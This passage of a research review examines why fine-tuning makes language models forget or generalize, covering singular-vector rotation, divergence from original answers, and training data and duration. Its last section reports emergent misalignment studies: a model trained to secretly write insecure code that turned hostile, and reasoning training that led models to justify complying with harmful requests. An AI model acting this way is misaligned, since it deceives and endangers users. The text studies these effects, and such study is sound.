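In both rows the best checkpoint was the model before any fine-tuning, so performance had no early peak and only fell, then partly recovered. The larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 67.0 to 59.5, then rose to 65.2 with reinforcement learning that used only mathematics problems. Those problems could hardly have taught the model the facts again, so much of the lost ability must still have been in it. This counts against information loss and in favour of the explanation that the model had stopped using some of its knowledge.

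The repair account covers reinforcement learning that follows supervised fine-tuning. It does not explain the results of Shi and colleagues, who started from the original model, which had no damage to repair, and still raised its SciQ score from 78.5% to 89.5%. Reinforcement learning on the original model can also lower scores. When Jin and colleagues ran 400 steps of it directly on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5.

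### Weight rotation

To find out what changes in the weights, Jin and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The matrix maps each column of $V$ to the matching column of $U$, scaled by a singular value from the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions. Fine-tuning can therefore change how strongly a layer responds (the singular values) or which directions it responds to (the singular vectors).

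The singular values hardly changed, by at most about 0.005. Restoring the old values had almost no effect on accuracy, but restoring old singular vectors had a large effect. In the Llama model, restoring the top 768 or the last 1,024 vectors recovered some accuracy under the new rule, while restoring the top 2,560 severely reduced accuracy under the old rule. Jin and colleagues conclude that forgetting is associated with rotation of the singular vectors.

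Part of this result follows from the mathematics. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

and replace both zeros with 0.01. The singular values change by only about 0.006, but the singular vectors rotate by 32°. When singular values lie close together, almost any small update looks like a rotation, whether or not it causes forgetting. And if the singular values have barely changed, restoring *all* the old vectors simply gives back the old weights, so the old behaviour has to return. Only the partial restorations are informative, and in Qwen they had little effect on accuracy under the new rule. Jin and colleagues say themselves that their tests do not amount to a complete causal theory.

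A more direct approach is to prevent the rotation during training. Jin and colleagues tried this by removing from each update the part that acts on the strongest singular directions. At checkpoint 800, accuracy under the new rule was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it, and accuracy under the old rule was about the same in both cases. At checkpoint 1,100, the protection made no difference.

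*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss instead. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the top $k$ singular vectors of the original weights $W_0$, the penalty for each matrix is

$$\lambda\, \big\| U_k^\top (W - W_0)\, V_k \big\|^2.$$

With $k = 768$, the penalty reduced the average drop in score on tests outside mathematics from 1.42 to 0.67 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics score also improved slightly. For a Llama model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning had caused no such drop, and the penalty changed little. The effects are modest and do not isolate the role of rotation, because the penalty also restricts changes in the strongest singular values and does not stop the protected directions from tilting towards the unprotected ones.

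The same comparison includes a method that does not use singular vectors, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the training signal for each word of an example by the probability the model already gives that word, so unexpected words change the model less. This reduced the loss outside mathematics even further, to 0.42 points, but left the mathematics score below the original model's.

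### Distance from the original model's answers

The success of that method would make sense if forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its own way of answering. Shenfeld and colleagues propose a measure of this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

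They illustrate it with a task in which a small network is given a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for an even digit the original network answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and an odd digit 20%. One fine-tuned network answers "4" 73.5% of the time and "8" 24.5%, and another answers "4" 1% of the time and "8" 97%. Both are right 98% of the time, but the divergence is about 0.3 for the first and 2.6 for the second.

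Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it can only reward answers that the model already gives. The solution that supervised fine-tuning reaches depends on the examples. In the digit task, the divergence predicted how much the network forgot about classifying clothes with an $R^2$ of 0.96, and a single curve fit both methods. In language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting.

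The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities as well as reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a related result for language models. Supervised fine-tuning on new answers that the model generated for each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, but using answers generated once by the initial model was not enough to prevent it.

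### How much training, and on what

Reinforcement learning also usually gets more data than supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning used eight answers to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but it came close when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, and did about as well when 98,000 wrong answers were added. Wrong answers may help because many of their steps are still correct.

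Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers it trained on came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from a stronger model. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning benefited from earlier reinforcement learning.

Some of these scores may reflect the form of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before fine-tuning and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning on one answer per problem from the stronger model, it scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model was probably not answering in a form the grading program could read.

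Ren and colleagues found that generalization also depends on training time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, scores on several other tests had barely risen or had fallen, as earlier studies had reported. But after eight passes, most were higher than the original model's. Repeating the data helped even when the number of training steps was the same. With 640 steps, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The original model had scored 44.1%.

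This is almost the reverse of what Jin and colleagues saw in the card game, where out-of-distribution accuracy rose first and then fell. Their examples were short formulas that all followed one fixed rule, whereas long worked solutions contain more to learn. Another experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained the same model on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game about reaching a target number, its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. When they trained it instead on more varied mathematics problems without long reasoning, the scores fell to 38.4% and 20.4%. The game solutions transferred better despite their narrower subject matter, apparently because they showed general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained less and tended to copy only the length of the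 solutions.

### What would decide between the accounts

The three accounts of forgetting are compatible in principle, since a model that moves far from its original answers may also acquire new features and rotate its weights. To find out which change matters, one could fine-tune copies of one model on answers from different sources (the model itself, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or a stronger teacher), keeping the number of answers and the learning rate the same. If copies with equally large rotations forget very different amounts, rotation is not the cause. If copies equally far from the original model's answers forget different amounts, that distance is not enough to explain forgetting. One could also easily check the 400-step run by Jin and colleagues, since the account of Shenfeld and colleagues implies that it moved the model's answers on the training problems a long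 way.

These measurements do not show whether the model's representations still contain the knowledge behind the lost ability. One could test this for the model that fell from 78.5% to 51.8% on SciQ by training linear probes to pick the correct answers, one on its activations and one on the original model's. A much worse result for the fine-tuned model's probe would suggest that the information was lost, while similar results would suggest that the model still has the knowledge but no longer uses it.

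### Narrow training with broad effects

GENIES, a benchmark that Clymer and colleagues published in 2023, gave an early sign that the effects of fine-tuning may not stay close to the training data. They should stay close if fine-tuning only makes representations too narrow. The benchmark tests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on examples that differ from those they learned from. Reward models trained to prefer answers that follow instructions often preferred text that resembled ordinary internet text instead. Methods that use the models' internal representations generalized better than fine-tuning but still failed often. In 2026, probes for correct answers had similar trouble with new kinds of questions.

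Emergent misalignment is a harder case for the hypothesis. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, fine-tuning on the same code had almost no such effect.

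Researchers at OpenAI later traced the change to features that represent kinds of characters, or personas. The most important one was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Fine-tuning probably strengthened this feature because a malicious character could explain why an assistant would secretly write insecure code. The model already used the feature to represent such characters in general, so strengthening it affected answers far beyond code. The model generalized too widely from its examples, which is the opposite of overfitting. The result also resembles the Alice and Bob experiment, except that nobody had deliberately taught the model the second character.

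Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long worked solutions to mathematics problems also had a broad side effect. It improved the models' reasoning in several subjects but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models' reasoning before they answered included justifications for complying, such as that a request was for educational purposes. The increase in compliance was much smaller when the training data included only the final explanations and answers to the same problems. Because the subject matter was the same in both cases, Ren and colleagues attribute the increase to the habits of reasoning the models had learned.
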